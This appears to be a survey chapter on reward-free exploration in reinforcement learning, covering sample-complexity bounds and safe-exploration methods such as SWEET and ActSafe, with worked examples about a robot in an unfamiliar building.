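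An agent that knows its reward needs far fewer episodes. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved a lower bound of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ for a known reward, and a survey by Steier (2026), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, lists the same expression as the settled rate. Reward-agnostic exploration lies between the two extremes, since the agent must be ready for a modest list of $N$ rewards fixed beforehand. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that needs $H^5SA\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and Li and colleagues reduced this to $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ for small enough $\varepsilon$.

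The last column of the table gives each expression for $S=100$, $A=4$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Reward | Result | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Enough: Jin and colleagues | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 billion |
| Any | Enough: Ménard and colleagues | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 billion |
| Any | Necessary: Ridel and Cohen | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 billion |
| Fixed list | Enough for small $\varepsilon$: Li and colleagues | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 40 million |
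| Known | Necessary: Darwiche Domingues and colleagues | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 40 million |

Being ready for any reward therefore costs about 4 billion episodes, against 40 million for a known reward:

$$\frac{10^3\times100^2\times4}{0.1^2}=4\times10^9,\qquad\frac{10^3\times100\times4}{0.1^2}=4\times10^7.$$

The ratio is exactly $S$, the number of states. It stays the same when transitions do not change from step to step, because both expressions then lose one factor of $H$.

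The robot's doors presumably lead to the same rooms at every step, so the estimate is $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which comes to 4 million episodes for its ten states and four actions. At a minute per episode, that is about seven and a half years. Extra robots would help. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives a method by which many agents exploring in parallel can learn the dynamics in only $H$ rounds. These figures are for the worst case. If the robot knew that each action always has the same result, it would have to try each of its 40 state-action pairs only once.

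### Why the number of states counts twice

An agent that knows its reward doesn't need a full model of its environment. To compare two actions, it needs to know how good the next state will be on average, which is one number for each action in each state. A full model gives the probability of every possible next state. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a transition model has $S^2A$ entries and a reward function only $SA$. In the example, that is 40,000 entries versus 400 for each step.

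A larger model does not necessarily need more data, because errors in its entries may cancel. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 places with equal probability, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. It will record each place about 100 times, give or take 10. If the agent is rewarded for reaching any of 50 places chosen in advance, the errors largely cancel, and its estimate of their combined probability is typically off by half a percentage point.

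A guarantee for every reward must cover one that gives points for exactly those places that came up more often than expected. With that reward, the errors add up, and the estimate is about 4 points too high. The agent could then choose this action over another that is really 2 points better. Reducing the error to half a point would take about 64 times as much data, and that multiple grows in proportion to the number of places.

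Jin and colleagues prove the lower bound with an environment in which the agent starts in one state and chooses one of $A$ actions, which takes it to one of $2n$ final states with almost equal probabilities. The agent only has to learn the small differences between those probabilities. If it can find a good policy for every way of assigning rewards to the final states, its policies are enough to identify which of exponentially many possible sets of probabilities is the true one. Identifying the true set takes on the order of $n$ bits of information about each action. Each attempt supplies only about $\varepsilon^2$ bits, because the probabilities are so nearly equal, so the agent needs about $nA/\varepsilon^2$ attempts.

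Jin and colleagues then place $n$ such starting states at the ends of a branching corridor. The agent knows the corridor, but each end has its own unknown probabilities. The agent might later be rewarded for going to any one of the ends and choosing well there, so it must learn about all of them. That multiplies the total by $n$ again. Since $n$ is proportional to $S$, the total includes one factor of $S$ for the states an action can start from and another for the states it can lead to. The agent also keeps collecting reward in the final states until the episode ends, so a small error in probability lowers the total reward by about $H$ times as much. The agent must therefore reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon/H$, which contributes the factor $H^2$.

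Ridel and Cohen added a waiting room, which lets the agent stay at the entrance for up to about $H/4$ steps. The probabilities at the ends of the corridor are different for each departure time, and some rewards require the agent to leave at one exact moment. Each episode includes only one departure, so it provides data about only one departure time. The agent therefore has to learn roughly $H/4$ separate environments, which adds the third factor of $H$.

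The proof by Darwiche Domingues and colleagues for a known reward also has a waiting state and a branching corridor, but only two final states, one good and one bad. A single combination of moment, place and action slightly raises the chance of reaching the good one. The agent must test each of roughly $HSA$ combinations about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ times. It has only one pair of outcomes to distinguish, so the total has only one factor of $S$.

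### Goals in a sealed envelope

Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent still needs the extra factor of $S$ when a single reward exists from the beginning but the agent cannot see it while exploring. The results on fixed lists show that it does not, at least for small $\varepsilon$. In the setting of Li and colleagues, the rewards stay hidden throughout exploration and need only be independent of the data. For example, the robot's owner could write down a thousand possible jobs, keep the list sealed while the robot explores overnight, and open it in the morning.

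The envelope works because it keeps the errors in the robot's records unrelated to the jobs. With $N$ jobs there are $N$ chances for an unlucky match, but the probability of a large error falls exponentially as data accumulate, so increasing the data by a factor of $\log N$ is enough to compensate. The natural logarithm is about 7 for a thousand jobs and 14 for a million. The list still has to be modest in size, because there are $2^S$ ways to choose which of $S$ states give reward. The logarithm of $2^S$ is proportional to $S$, so listing every choice brings back the extra factor of $S$.

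The factor $S$ therefore comes mostly from requiring a guarantee that holds even when someone chooses the goal after seeing the data. Designers can do this without ill will when they watch the agent and then revise its reward. So can researchers who reanalyse a clinical trial for an outcome that nobody specified when designing it, which is one of Steier's examples of reward-free exploration. Neither group is likely to choose the worst possible reward, so the full factor overstates how much data they would need.

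At moderate accuracy, though, the proven saving from a fixed list is smaller than the table suggests. Li and colleagues' bound has a second term, $H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$, which is negligible only when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. In the example it comes to about $2.6\times10^{17}$ episodes. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm reduces the term to $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$, or 4 billion, which is still a hundred times the 40 million in the table. Their bound gives the full saving only when $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/(SH)$, which is 0.001 here. They acknowledge that a gap remains at lower accuracy, and nobody has shown whether an agent needs the additional episodes.

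Steier estimates that reward-free exploration becomes worthwhile once an agent faces about $S$ different tasks, because exploring separately for each of them would take as many samples. This comparison is fair if the agent would otherwise start afresh for every task. If the designers can list the tasks in advance, reward-agnostic exploration is better, since the number of samples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks.

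### Even coverage as a convex optimisation

Jin and colleagues cover the environment by practising for one state at a time. Ridel and Cohen describe the ideal coverage directly. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that a policy has the agent in state $s$ taking action $a$ at step $h$. The ideal exploration policy solves

$$\min_{\mu}\;-\sum_{s,a,h}\log\mu_h(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over everything that some policy can achieve. The logarithm heavily penalises neglect, because $-\log\mu$ grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero. (With a separate unknown for each combination, this is the D-optimal criterion again.) The problem is convex: a mixture of two achievable sets of probabilities is also achievable, and the function has no false minima where a search could get stuck.

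Take a robot that chooses once between two doors. The left door leads to room 1. The right door leads to room 2 with probability 0.1 and to room 3 with probability 0.9. If the robot goes left with probability $p$, and we count only the rooms, it should maximise

$$\log p+\log\big(0.1(1-p)\big)+\log\big(0.9(1-p)\big),$$

which gives $p=1/3$. It takes the right door twice as often because there are two rooms to learn about behind it.

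At the minimum, no small change of policy can improve the objective. From that condition it follows that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{\mu^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu^{\star}_h(s,a)}\le SAH,$$

where $\mu^\star$ is the solution. In the example with three rooms, always going left gives $1/(1/3)=3$, and always going right gives $0.1/(1/15)+0.9/(3/5)=3$. Both equal the number of rooms, so the data serve either plan equally well. Maximising the entropy of the states visited is a more familiar way to seek even coverage, but Jin and colleagues calculated that the known method for doing so would need a number of episodes proportional to $S^5$.

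The robot cannot solve the problem in advance, because it doesn't know which probabilities are achievable. Ridel and Cohen let it approach the solution as it explores. In each episode, the artificial reward for a combination of state, action and step is $1/(c+n)$, where $n$ is the number of times the robot has already been there and $c$ is a constant that keeps the rewards small. Summed over all episodes, the rewards approximate $1/\mu$, the slope of the logarithm, so pursuing them moves the robot towards the minimum. Li and colleagues had handled a similar problem by rerunning a complete learning algorithm every round. Ridel and Cohen need only one continuous run, which shrinks the second term of the bound.

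The agent then collects data with the average of the policies it has used. Once it is given the reward, it plans pessimistically, subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of any action it has rarely tried. When data are scarce, the resulting policy may be too cautious, but it is less likely to rely on an estimate that is too high by chance.

### Large and continuous environments

All these bounds assume that the states can be counted. Twenty objects that may each be in or out of place make about a million states, and with the other numbers unchanged, the bound rises to more than $4\times10^{17}$ episodes. An agent in such an environment has to generalise from states it has visited to states it has not.

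*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes each state and action by $d$ features, which are numbers supplied by a designer or a trained network. If the transition probabilities are linear functions of the features, about $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, however many states there are. The agent's artificial reward is its own uncertainty, which is high where the features differ from those in its data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that later work has reduced the number of episodes to $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is within a factor of $H$ of the lower bound. With 20 features, ten steps per episode and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the number falls from 800 billion to 400 million.

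The features also restrict the goals. "Any reward" now means any linear function of the features, so if no feature records whether the floor is wet, nobody can reward the robot for mopping it. Choosing the features therefore partly decides the goal, which exploration was supposed to leave open.

Wang and colleagues also found a case in which not knowing the goal increases the number of episodes needed by far more than a factor of $S$. They weakened the assumption so that only the optimal values, the best total reward obtainable after each action, are linear in the features. Any reward-free algorithm then needs exponentially many episodes, even if nothing in the environment is random. If the reward is known, a polynomial number is enough in these deterministic environments. The exponential requirement also disappears if the agent has a simulator that it can start from any state.

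For continuous environments, a common assumption is that similar actions in similar situations have similar results. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express this with kernels, which are functions that measure similarity. For one widely used family of kernels, the number of episodes needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{2+m/\nu}$, where $m$ is the number of values needed to describe a state and an action, and $\nu$ measures how smoothly results vary. With $m=10$ and $\nu=2.5$, halving the error multiplies the data needed by 64, compared with 4 if the exponent were 2. This dependence on $\varepsilon$ matches a known lower bound for one-step problems, so no algorithm can improve on it in general. Learning without a simulator increases the number of episodes by only one more factor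 of $H$.

Practical systems mostly use deep neural networks. Some theoretical guarantees hold for extremely wide networks trained in small steps, but Steier judges that guarantees are largely absent for networks as people ordinarily train them, so the evidence for those is experimental. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues derived an exploration method from the theory and tested it in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that have to move in various ways. It did as well as or better than the leading methods for exploring without a reward. Such results show that the approach can work on a benchmark, but not that an agent is ready for a reward nobody has tried.

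### Restarts and breakages

In this theory, the agent automatically returns to the start after every $H$ steps, whatever it did. The final states of the environments in the lower-bound proofs are traps that the agent cannot leave within an episode, but they do no lasting damage because the next episode begins back at the start. In a real building, someone would have to fetch the robot from behind the locking door and put the cabinet back together, possibly millions of times.

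Pure exploration carries no penalty for damage, so the agent is "free to make mistakes", as Ménard and colleagues put it, and the algorithms depend on that freedom. The cabinet is broken in five of the robot's ten states. Under the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, half of the robot's hundred artificial rewards would therefore be for being in a particular room at a particular step with the cabinet broken. The robot would practise breaking the cabinet until it could do so reliably and at the right step. Ridel and Cohen's objective also pushes the robot to break the cabinet, because the objective becomes infinite for any policy that never does.

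This harm follows directly from requiring the robot to be ready for any reward. A reward might favor breaking cabinets, and a robot that has never broken one can't be sure of earning it. Designers who are certain that no acceptable job involves breaking the cabinet could drop those rewards from the guarantee, and the robot would no longer need data from states where the cabinet is broken. It would still have to avoid those states while learning how the building works, which requires a limit on harm during exploration and a policy that respects the limit from the first episode.

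## SWEET: exploring under a safety limit from a known safe policy

A safety limit on the final policy alone is easy to combine with reward-free exploration. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) lets the agent explore freely and applies the limits only during planning. The method uses a set of weights to combine the limited quantities into one artificial reward, computes the best policy for that reward, runs the policy for one episode to see how far it misses the limits, then adjusts the weights and repeats. The exploration data already cover each new reward, so the limits add few episodes. But the limits don't apply during exploration, so the robot in the unfamiliar building could still spend the whole night breaking the cabinet.

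Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, extend the limit to the exploration phase. In their framework, SWEET (Safe reWard-frEe ExploraTion), the agent knows the cost of every action in every state, but it has no reward and does not know where its actions lead. Rewards and costs are scaled so that neither can total more than 1 in an episode. A policy is safe if its expected cost per episode is at most the limit $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs must be safe, including the first.

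### Why a safe start has to come from outside

Suppose the robot has to leave a room through one of two doors. One door opens onto a stairwell, where the robot would fall and incur a cost of 1. The robot knows this cost but not which door leads to the stairwell. If it goes left with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ when the stairwell is on the left and $1-p$ when it is on the right. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so for any limit below 0.5, no policy for the first episode is safe in both cases. A better learning algorithm cannot help, because there are no data yet to learn from.

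Huang and colleagues therefore give the agent a safe baseline policy, whose expected cost is at most $\tau-\kappa$. The agent must also know the margin $\kappa$, which is the part of the limit that the baseline leaves unused. The baseline does not have to do anything useful. Huang and colleagues point out that engineers often have one already, such as a rule-based driving system or the settings that experts use to run a mobile phone network, and that designers can also train one to imitate experts. Staying parked would work for the robot if its makers know that a parked robot harms nothing, but a car in the middle of a motorway cannot safely just stop.

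### One round of exploration

The agent repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy, which at first is the baseline, and record what happens. The agent may also deviate at random, by taking a random action with probability $\varepsilon_0$ at each of $t$ chosen steps. This raises the expected cost by at most $\varepsilon_0 t$.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities again from all the records.
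3. Compute an error bound $U(\pi)$ for each policy $\pi$. This is the most by which the estimated model could misjudge the policy's expected total, whatever the reward or cost.
4. Admit every policy whose estimated cost $\hat V_c(\pi)$ satisfies
$$\hat V_c(\pi)+U(\pi)\le\tau-\varepsilon_0 t.$$
If the baseline itself does not pass this test with a set amount $\tilde\kappa$ to spare, admit only the baseline.
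5. Choose the admitted policy with the largest error bound. If that bound is below a threshold and the baseline has passed its test, stop exploring. Otherwise return to step 1 with the chosen policy.

If the error bounds hold, the sum in step 4 is at least the policy's true expected cost, so every admitted policy is safe.

If the limit is 0.30 and the margin is 0.18, the baseline costs at most 0.12. This example leaves out the random deviations for now and sets $\tilde\kappa$ to half the margin, or 0.09. The agent can consider other policies only if the baseline's estimated cost plus its error bound is below 0.21. The estimate is 0.10 and the error bound is 0.05, so the total of 0.15 is low enough. A route past the kitchen has an estimated cost of 0.18 and an error bound of 0.08. The total of 0.26 is under the limit, so the agent admits it. A route through the storeroom has the same estimated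 cost but an error bound of 0.15. The agent rejects it because the total is 0.33, although the true cost may well be under the limit.

The error bounds come from counting how often the agent has tried each action. For an environment whose states can be listed, Huang and colleagues use a bonus from Ménard and colleagues that shrinks as $1/n$ after $n$ attempts at an action. A policy's error bound is four times the square root of the sum of the bonuses it would collect, so the bound falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Policies that pass through unfamiliar places have high error bounds, and in step 5 the agent goes to those places whenever step 4 allows it.

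### Learning about forbidden policies

The agent can still learn about the storeroom, because a policy can be partly random and so can mix the storeroom route with the baseline. If the agent took the storeroom route in five episodes out of six and the errors averaged, the mixture would have an estimated cost of 0.167 and an error bound of 0.133. The total is exactly 0.30, so the agent would admit the mixture and choose it over the kitchen route, which has a smaller error bound.

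In fact the error bound of a mixture is at least the average of the two bounds and often higher, a property called concavity. The agent may therefore have to give the storeroom a smaller share, but concavity still guarantees that some admitted mixture has an error bound of at least 0.133. Algorithms normally cap the estimated error for each action separately, since no total can exceed 1. To secure concavity, Huang and colleagues apply the cap after averaging over the actions.

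The proof that SWEET works depends on these mixtures, because any uncertainty about a rejected policy also appears, scaled down, in some mixture that the agent is allowed to run. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. Once no admitted policy has an error bound above the threshold $T$, no policy has one above about $2T/\Delta$. If the safest policy has an expected cost of 0.05, then $\Delta$ is 0.25, and the error bound for every policy in the building is at most about $8T$, including policies the agent was never allowed to run. A smaller $\Delta$ therefore requires a proportionally lower $T$ to reach the same accuracy. Since errors shrink only with the square root of the amount of data, the number of episodes grows in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$.

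### What "nearly no additional sample complexity" means

For environments with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Huang and colleagues prove the following. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that the agent runs during exploration is safe. Afterwards the agent can receive any reward, together with a new cost function and a new limit, and its planned policy will respect the new limit and come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that does. Ignoring constants and logarithms, exploration takes at most

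$$\frac{HSA\,(S+\log\frac1\delta)}{\Delta^2u^2}+\frac{HSA\,(S+\log\frac1\delta)}{\kappa^2}$$

episodes of $H$ steps, where

$$u=\min\Big\{\frac{\varepsilon}{2},\ \frac{\Delta_{\min}}{2},\ \frac{\varepsilon\,\Delta_{\min}}{5},\ \frac{\tau}{4},\ \frac{\kappa}{16}\Big\}$$

is the error that the agent can tolerate for any policy. $\Delta_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the gap $\Delta$ that covers the limit during exploration and any limit the agent might receive later.

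Without safety limits, this reduces to $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$, the same as the bound of Ménard and colleagues. (Their $H^3$ becomes $H$ because totals here run up to 1 instead of $H$.) With limits, the number of episodes still depends on $S$, $A$, $H$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way. The paper's title refers to this result, which is not obvious, because a limit might be expected to keep the agent from learning about whole regions of the environment.

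The title treats the margins as constants, but they are small under a strict limit because $\Delta$ can never be larger than the limit. Exploring safely can therefore still require many more episodes. The last two columns of the table give the number of episodes as a multiple of the number without limits, assuming that $\Delta_{\min}=\Delta$ and that $\varepsilon$ is small enough that the other terms hardly matter.

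| Where limits apply | Leading term | $\Delta=0.25$ | $\Delta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Exploration only | $HS^2A/(\Delta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 16 | 10,000 |
| Exploration and planning | $HS^2A/(\Delta^2\Delta_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 256 | 100 million |

A robot allowed at most a 1% chance of breaking the cabinet per episode is in the last column, even if it has a perfectly harmless policy to fall back on. The episode counts are upper bounds, and Huang and colleagues do not prove that the dependence on the margins is unavoidable, so a better algorithm might need far fewer episodes. The bounds also leave out computing time. Finding the most uncertain admitted policy is not always a convex problem, and Huang and colleagues report no experiments showing how hard it is in practice.

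Their second version is for environments with too many states to list. It assumes that the transition probabilities depend on $d$ hidden features, and that the agent has a finite list of candidate models, one of which is correct. This version uses the random deviations. At two consecutive steps of each episode, the agent takes a random action with probability $\kappa/6$, which can use up a third of the margin. In the example that is a probability of 3% at each of the two steps, and the bar for admission drops from 0.30 to 0.24, so the agent would have to reject the kitchen route as well. Exploration takes at most

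$$\frac{H^3d^4A^2\log\frac1\delta}{\kappa^2\Delta^2u^2}+\frac{H^3d^4A^2\log\frac1\delta}{\kappa^4}$$

episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms, with $\tau/6$ and $\kappa/24$ as the last two entries in $u$.

The bound no longer depends on the number of states, but its leading term now depends on the baseline's margin. With a small margin, the agent can take few random actions, and it relies on those for data about actions it would not otherwise try. With the margins of the example, $\kappa=0.18$ and $\Delta=0.25$, the leading term is about 500 times what it would be without safety limits. Without those limits, the underlying algorithm needs $H^3d^4A^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, an improvement on one earlier bound for such environments, which contained $H^{22}$ and $1/\varepsilon^{10}$. Both versions assume a finite set of actions, so continuous control, such as steering a robot arm,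 requires other methods.

### When tomorrow's limit is different

The robot's owner may well change the limit in the morning. If the new limit is looser, the best policy for the job could be one the robot was never allowed to run overnight. The guarantee covers that case, because the error bound is small for every policy.

If the new limit is stricter, or applies to something else, such as noise, the agent plans with the same caution as before. It considers only policies whose estimated cost under the new cost function, plus the error bound, is within the new limit. This can rule out the best safe policy if its cost is right at the limit. To show that the loss is small, Huang and colleagues mix the best policy with the safest one until the estimated cost plus the error bound is within the limit. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\Delta_{\min}$ is 0.2, which makes $u$ 0.004 or less. The safest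 policy then needs a share of at most $3u/\Delta_{\min}$, or 6%, so the mixture loses at most 0.06 of reward. Errors in the model add at most 0.008 to that loss, so the total stays below 0.1.

The argument fails if hardly any policy meets the new limit, because the mixture then has to consist mostly of the safest policy. Designers can choose the goal after exploration, but they have to estimate beforehand how tight a later limit could be, because the stopping threshold depends on $\Delta_{\min}$.

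### The harm function as part of the goal

SWEET also requires the complete cost function before the first episode, and one can object that a cost function already contains part of the goal. To write it, the robot's makers have to decide what counts as damage and how a scratched floor compares with a broken cabinet. These are judgements about what people value, as are those that go into a reward. If nobody has surveyed the building, the makers also have to decide how bad situations they have not seen would be.

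A gap in the cost function does more harm in SWEET than in a robot with a specific job. A robot that delivers parcels has little reason to touch an aquarium. SWEET's agent goes wherever its model is most uncertain, and if the makers forgot to give the aquarium a cost, emptying it raises a policy's uncertainty without raising its cost. The agent will therefore empty the aquarium repeatedly, provided its model records whether the aquarium is full. The cost function has to cover everything the robot can do, which is much more than it would do in the course of a job.

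In SWEET's defence, people can often agree on harms, such as a broken cabinet, before they agree on aims. The makers can also assign a cost to anything doubtful, though this tends to shrink the margins and lengthen exploration. And because the agent accepts a new cost function for planning, they can correct an omission before the job starts, though exploration will already have emptied the aquarium. The objection is sound, so the method suits cases where the goal is partly known, but those are common.

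### An average over episodes that restart

The limit applies to the expected cost of each episode. Huang and colleagues point out that this is stricter than most earlier work, which let low costs in some episodes make up for high costs in others. Expected cost is still an average, so at a limit of 0.01 the agent may use a policy that always breaks the cabinet, as long as it picks that policy only one time in a hundred and a harmless one otherwise.

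The agent also has a reason to run such mixtures, because it must still be ready for any reward. SWEET therefore limits the breakages without ruling them out. For the robot's ten states and four actions, with ten-step episodes and an accuracy of 1% of the maximum reward, $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ is 40 million episodes, before the extra factors for safety. At a limit of 0.01, the guarantee would permit 400,000 broken cabinets. A tighter limit may not reduce this total, because if a harmless policy exists, halving the limit halves the harm allowed per episode but quadruples the leading term in the number of episodes.

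SWEET also keeps the automatic restart after every episode. If the robot runs a 1% risk in each episode and nobody replaces the cabinet, the chance that the cabinet is still standing after a hundred episodes is about 37%. Getting locked in doesn't count toward the safety limit unless the makers assign it a cost. They could assign a cost of 1 to ending an episode away from the charging dock. This would cap the risk in any one episode, but in a real building the first failure would end the exploration.

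### Limits at every step

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) constrains the cost at each step rather than the average cost. Every state has a cost between 0 and 1, and a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold. Only the excess over the threshold counts as a violation, so a low-cost step can't make up for a high-cost one. An acceptable policy has zero probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Mixing in a little of a dangerous policy no longer helps, because following an unsafe policy even one percent of the time leaves some chance of entering an unsafe state.

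Under this rule the agent also has to avoid states that are harmless themselves but leave it no safe way to continue. For example, an agent at the top of a slippery ramp above a stairwell hasn't fallen yet, but any movement might make it fall. The algorithm finds such states by working backwards from the end of the episode. It marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has some chance of leading to a state it has already marked, so each unmarked state has at least one action that can't lead to a marked one.

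Xiong and colleagues' method needs less prior knowledge than SWEET. It assumes that a safe policy exists from the starting state, but doesn't give the agent one. The agent doesn't know the costs in advance either, and gets a noisy reading of a state's cost whenever it arrives there. A person or a sensor must still supply that reading, so the objection about the harm function applies here too. The drawback is that the agent violates the safety limit while exploring. It treats each state as safe until the readings show otherwise, and assumes that an action has no results beyond those it has seen. Among the actions that still look safe, it chooses the ones it has the most to learn about.

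With rewards of up to 1 per step, exploration takes about

$$\Big(\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^2}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

episodes. The first term is what the algorithm they built on needs without any safety limit, and the second fades as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Over $T$ steps of exploration, the violations add up to at most about

$$S^2AH^2+\sqrt{ST}.$$

The first part comes from actions with results that the agent has not seen before. After such a result, the agent may have no safe way to continue, and the rest of the episode can add up to $H$ in violations. At most $S^2AH$ such results can occur. The second part comes from misjudged costs, which the agent corrects as it collects more readings. For the robot, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ out of a possible 10, the formula gives roughly 240,000 in violations over 4 billion steps. The average per step falls towards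 zero as exploration continues, but this doesn't help if the first violation is irreversible. The final policy may also violate the safety limit, since the guarantee allows an expected violation of up to $\varepsilon$ per episode.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 11 states and five actions, in 100 runs of 500 episodes each. The planned policy's safety violations fell to zero, and its reward reached the maximum a safe policy can earn. A standard reward-free algorithm kept producing policies that broke the safety limit, which is unsurprising because it wasn't designed to respect one.

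They also proved a lower bound for agents that learn with rewards. If an agent's average loss per episode is at most 1/24 of the maximum reward in every environment, then in some environment its total violations are at least on the order of $\sqrt{ST}$. As in the problem of the two doors, an agent can avoid this only by performing poorly in some environment.

Designers of later methods with limits at every step face the same choice. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) review several of these methods in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*. Those that keep the agent within the limit throughout learning start from known safe actions or policies, while those that don't need this knowledge only bound the sum of the violations. Zuo and colleagues' own algorithm is of the second kind. It handles costs that depend on both state and action, and its violations over $K$ episodes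 total at most about $H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2$.

Their main finding is that safety limits can make part of the learning easier. A limit may exclude the actions with the least predictable results, so that the agent needs less data to tell good from bad among the rest. In the extreme case, where no safe policy's total reward varies from one episode to the next, the agent's cumulative loss in a given environment grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of episodes. The agent must still work out which actions are unsafe, and a lower bound shows that this added difficulty is unavoidable. But Zuo and colleagues' agent sees its reward from the start. An agent that has to be ready for any reward gains less from predictable totals, because a later reward may depend on differences that don't affect the present one.

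## ActSafe: exploring only where a learned model indicates safety

SWEET measures uncertainty by counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A robot arm or a car has continuously varying positions and speeds and almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its counts would stay at zero or one. Such an agent has to generalize from similar actions, for example by using the effect of a 10-newton push to predict that of an 11-newton push. *ActSafe*, an October 2024 paper from ETH Zürich and UC Berkeley, introduces a method that does this with a learned model of the dynamics. The agent starts with a set of policies that the designers know to be safe, explores without using a reward, and adds a policy to the set only if it would be safe under every model that still fits the data.

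### Predictions with error bars

The agent's next state is $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+w_t$, where $f$ is unknown and $w_t$ is random noise. As in SWEET, the agent knows the costs in advance. In the theoretical version, it estimates $f$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best guess for the next state and a standard deviation for the error in that guess. The standard deviation after $n$ episodes, $\sigma_n(s,a)$, is small near past data and grows with distance from them. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $f(s,a)$ is within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of the best guess for every $s$, $a$ and $n$. The set of plausible models, $\mathcal{M}_n$, contains the functions that have stayed within these bounds so far.

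Suppose the robot in the unfamiliar building is learning to push a trolley, and the fragile cabinet stands 200 cm ahead. The table gives the range of distances the trolley might roll under the plausible models.

| Force of the push | At first | After trials at 20 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 newtons | 46–54 cm | 47–53 cm |
| 20 newtons | 60–140 cm | 95–105 cm |
| 30 newtons | 70–230 cm | 110–190 cm |

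The best guess is that the hardest push, 30 newtons, would move the trolley 150 cm, well short of the cabinet. The robot still rejects that push at first, because the trolley hits the cabinet under some plausible models. It tries the 20-newton push instead, which is the more uncertain of the two it may use. The results also narrow the range of predictions for the 30-newton push, enough for the robot to allow that push before ever trying it.

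For whole policies, ActSafe computes the worst plausible cost,

$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}J_c(\pi,f),$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ in an episode if the dynamics are $f$. Like SWEET's agent, it then runs the most uncertain of the permitted policies $\mathcal{S}_n$, here the one that maximises

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t\lVert\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big].$$

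The agent is therefore pessimistic about safety and optimistic about learning. It assumes the most harmful plausible dynamics when it decides which policies are allowed, and the most informative plausible dynamics when it chooses among those policies. Because $\sigma_n$ measures only the uncertainty that more data would remove, the agent has no lasting reason to watch random noise, such as a screen of static.

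### How the permitted set grows

In the theoretical version, a new policy $\pi$ joins the set if some policy $\pi'$ already in it satisfies

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d.$$

Here $d$ is the safety limit, and $D$ is the most that switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ could add to the expected cost. Say the limit is 0.30 and the worst plausible cost of a known policy is 0.25. The agent can then add to the set only policies with $D$ of at most 0.05. If more data bring the worst plausible cost down to 0.12, it can add policies with $D$ up to 0.18. It runs some of those, learns more about them, and extends the set again.

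The distance $D$ adds up two effects at each step. A different action may itself cost more, and it may lead to a different next state, after which everything may cost more. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$, then

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t}\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2C_{\max}\}+HC_{\max}\min\{L_f\Delta_t/\sigma_w,\,1\}\Big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the noise. $L_c$ and $L_f$ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the cost and the next state can change.

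This measure is very cautious. With ten steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the second term alone is 100 times the average of $L_f\Delta_t/\sigma_w$. To keep $D$ below 0.18, the new policy may shift the next state by at most about 0.2% of the noise. If the robot's position varies by a centimetre from one attempt to the next, the largest allowed shift is about a fiftieth of a millimetre. The set still grows, but reaching a noticeably different policy can take many expansions.

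### Safe policies that stay out of reach

Some safe policies may never be added to the permitted set. Suppose the cabinet stands in the middle of a corridor, and the robot knows a safe way past it on the left. The way past on the right is just as safe, but to get there through small changes, the robot would have to pass through policies that drive straight into the cabinet. More data would not help, because those intermediate policies are unsafe.

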